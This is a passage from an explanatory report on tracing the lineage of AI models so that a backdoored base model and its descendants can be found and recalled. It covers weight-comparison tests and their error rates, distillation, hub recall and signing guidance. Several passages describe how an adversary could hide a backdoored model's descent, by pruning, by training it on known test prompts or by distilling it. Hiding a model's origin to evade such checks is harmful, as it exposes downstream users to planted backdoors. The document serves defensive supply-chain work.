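Removing 10% of the weights before fine-tuning hardly affected the results for image models. Heavier pruning hid the descent of language models and image generators more effectively, but also damaged them. An adversary who knew the test prompts could partly disguise a language model by training it to answer them like an unrelated model. Using new prompts would easily counter this.

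#### Limits of the test

The language-model results come from few model families. The Llama experiment used five parent models and 22 further fine-tuned models, all from Hugging Face, so its error rates are less certain than they appear. A separate test of 20 models from four other families gave similar rates.

Even low error rates cause problems when searching a whole hub. Suppose 10,000 models have the same architecture as Alder's and 200 of them descend from it. At the rates for the Llama family, the test would find 194 of the descendants but also flag 196 unrelated models. The test is much more useful for checking a suspected relationship than for finding one.

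The formula also requires θ₀. For a base model trained from scratch, θ₀ is usually the random weights that training started from, which publishers rarely release. Shang and colleagues did not have them for Llama 3.1 8B, so they used Llama itself as the starting point and tested whether models descended from fine-tuned versions of it. An investigator could test Cedar's model against Birch's in the same way, with Alder's weights as θ₀. Testing Cedar's model directly against Alder's would require Alder to supply its initial weights, which it might refuse to do if it had planted a backdoor.

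A positive result does not show that the child has the backdoor, either, because fine-tuning may have removed it.

### Why distillation is harder to trace

A fine-tuned model's weights remain related to its parent's, but a distilled student may start from unrelated weights and may have a different architecture. The difference between the parent's and student's weights, θ_P − θ_C, is then uninformative, and it is undefined if the weights have different shapes.

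Shang and colleagues tried to work around this by distilling the suspected student into a new model with the parent's architecture and starting weights, then testing the new model. They simulated an adversary who steals an image classifier with 89.9% accuracy, fine-tunes it, and distils the result into a small network with three convolutional layers.

| Accuracy of the distilled student | Students correctly traced |
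|---|---|
| 65.4% | 76% |
| 50.3% | 54% |
| 48.6% | 36% |

Students that imitated the original model better were easier to trace. Shang and colleagues conclude that an adversary could escape detection only by accepting a very inaccurate model. They call the 76% detection rate for the best students almost perfect, but the test missed about a quarter of these students, and even the best students were far less accurate than the original. They report no false positive rate for this experiment and did not repeat it with language models.

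Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence of descent than related weights. Two student models may behave alike because they were trained on the same public dataset or distilled from the same third model. A developer can also publish a teacher model's answers as a dataset without naming the teacher, so anyone who later trains on the dataset may not know which model generated it.

DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers. A comparison of weights should trace this model to Meta, because its weights come from Llama. But the behaviour that CrowdStrike found probably came from R1, which contributed none of the weights. Hugging Face lists four relationships for its base_model field, and distillation is not one of them. A developer can name the teacher in the model card's text, but somebody searching for models derived from R1 may still miss the model.

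### Whether a hub can recall a model

Suppose a researcher discovers the trigger in Alder's model. The hub can easily find exact copies, because they have the same hash. It can also list the models that name Alder's as their base, then those that name one of these, and so on. Each developer can then test their model with the trigger and with similar control strings, which is far easier than searching for an unknown backdoor. This is the main practical reason to keep lineage records, even though they cannot prevent the original attack.

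When records are missing, a search finds a smaller share of a model's descendants with each generation. If each uploader names the parent 80% of the time, independently of the others, the search finds 80% of the first generation, 64% of the second and 51% of the third. Laufer and colleagues found that model families vary widely in size and structure, so the losses can also be very uneven. If most of a family descended from one fine-tuned model whose maker had not named its parent, a search would miss most of the family.

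The hub must then warn people. When a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face displays a message to users of that repository and advises the owner to remove the file. This procedure is for malware, and the warning concerns the infected repository, so a similar warning about Alder's model might not reach Cedar's users. Hugging Face can remove a repository, as it did with the malicious models described earlier, but it cannot delete downloaded copies or products that contain them.

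Replacing the base model also takes longer with each generation, because Cedar would have to either wait for Birch to retrain or start again from another model. LoRA adapters made for Alder's model would probably not work properly with a replacement, because an adapter depends on the exact weights it was trained with.

The closest precedent involves LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. It recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate this because no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it.

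A hub can stop distributing a backdoored model and find the descendants whose lineage is accurately recorded, but it would miss private products, undeclared derivatives and most models distilled from it.

### Current practice and official guidance

Signing tools have been ready for general use since April 2025, when *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue, NGC (NVIDIA). On Hugging Face, signing commits is optional. In June 2026 the site began letting developers publish from automated build systems without storing a password-like token in those systems (Hugging Face). This makes it harder for an attacker to upload files in a publisher's name, but does not help if the attacker has already compromised the build system.

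NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. It expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has been asking how the deal would affect competition, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. In its announcement, NVIDIA promised to keep the site open to all developers and said it could help improve safety and model evaluation, but made no commitment on model signing or lineage. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive expects the investment to lead to better tools for provenance and vetting.

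Most official guidance is voluntary. The US standards institute NIST warns in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) that backdoors in pretrained models can survive fine-tuning. The report defines common terms and surveys defences, but imposes no duties. The security foundation OWASP notes in the supply-chain entry of its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications that model cards do not guarantee a model's origin. It recommends using verifiable sources, checking signatures and file hashes, and keeping an inventory of components.

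The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls on developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. In May 2025, American agencies and their allies published guidance on AI data security that recommends signatures and provenance records for training data.

Once the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 15 will legally require measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the pretrained components of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The article does not require signatures or lineage records, so companies will have some freedom in how they comply.
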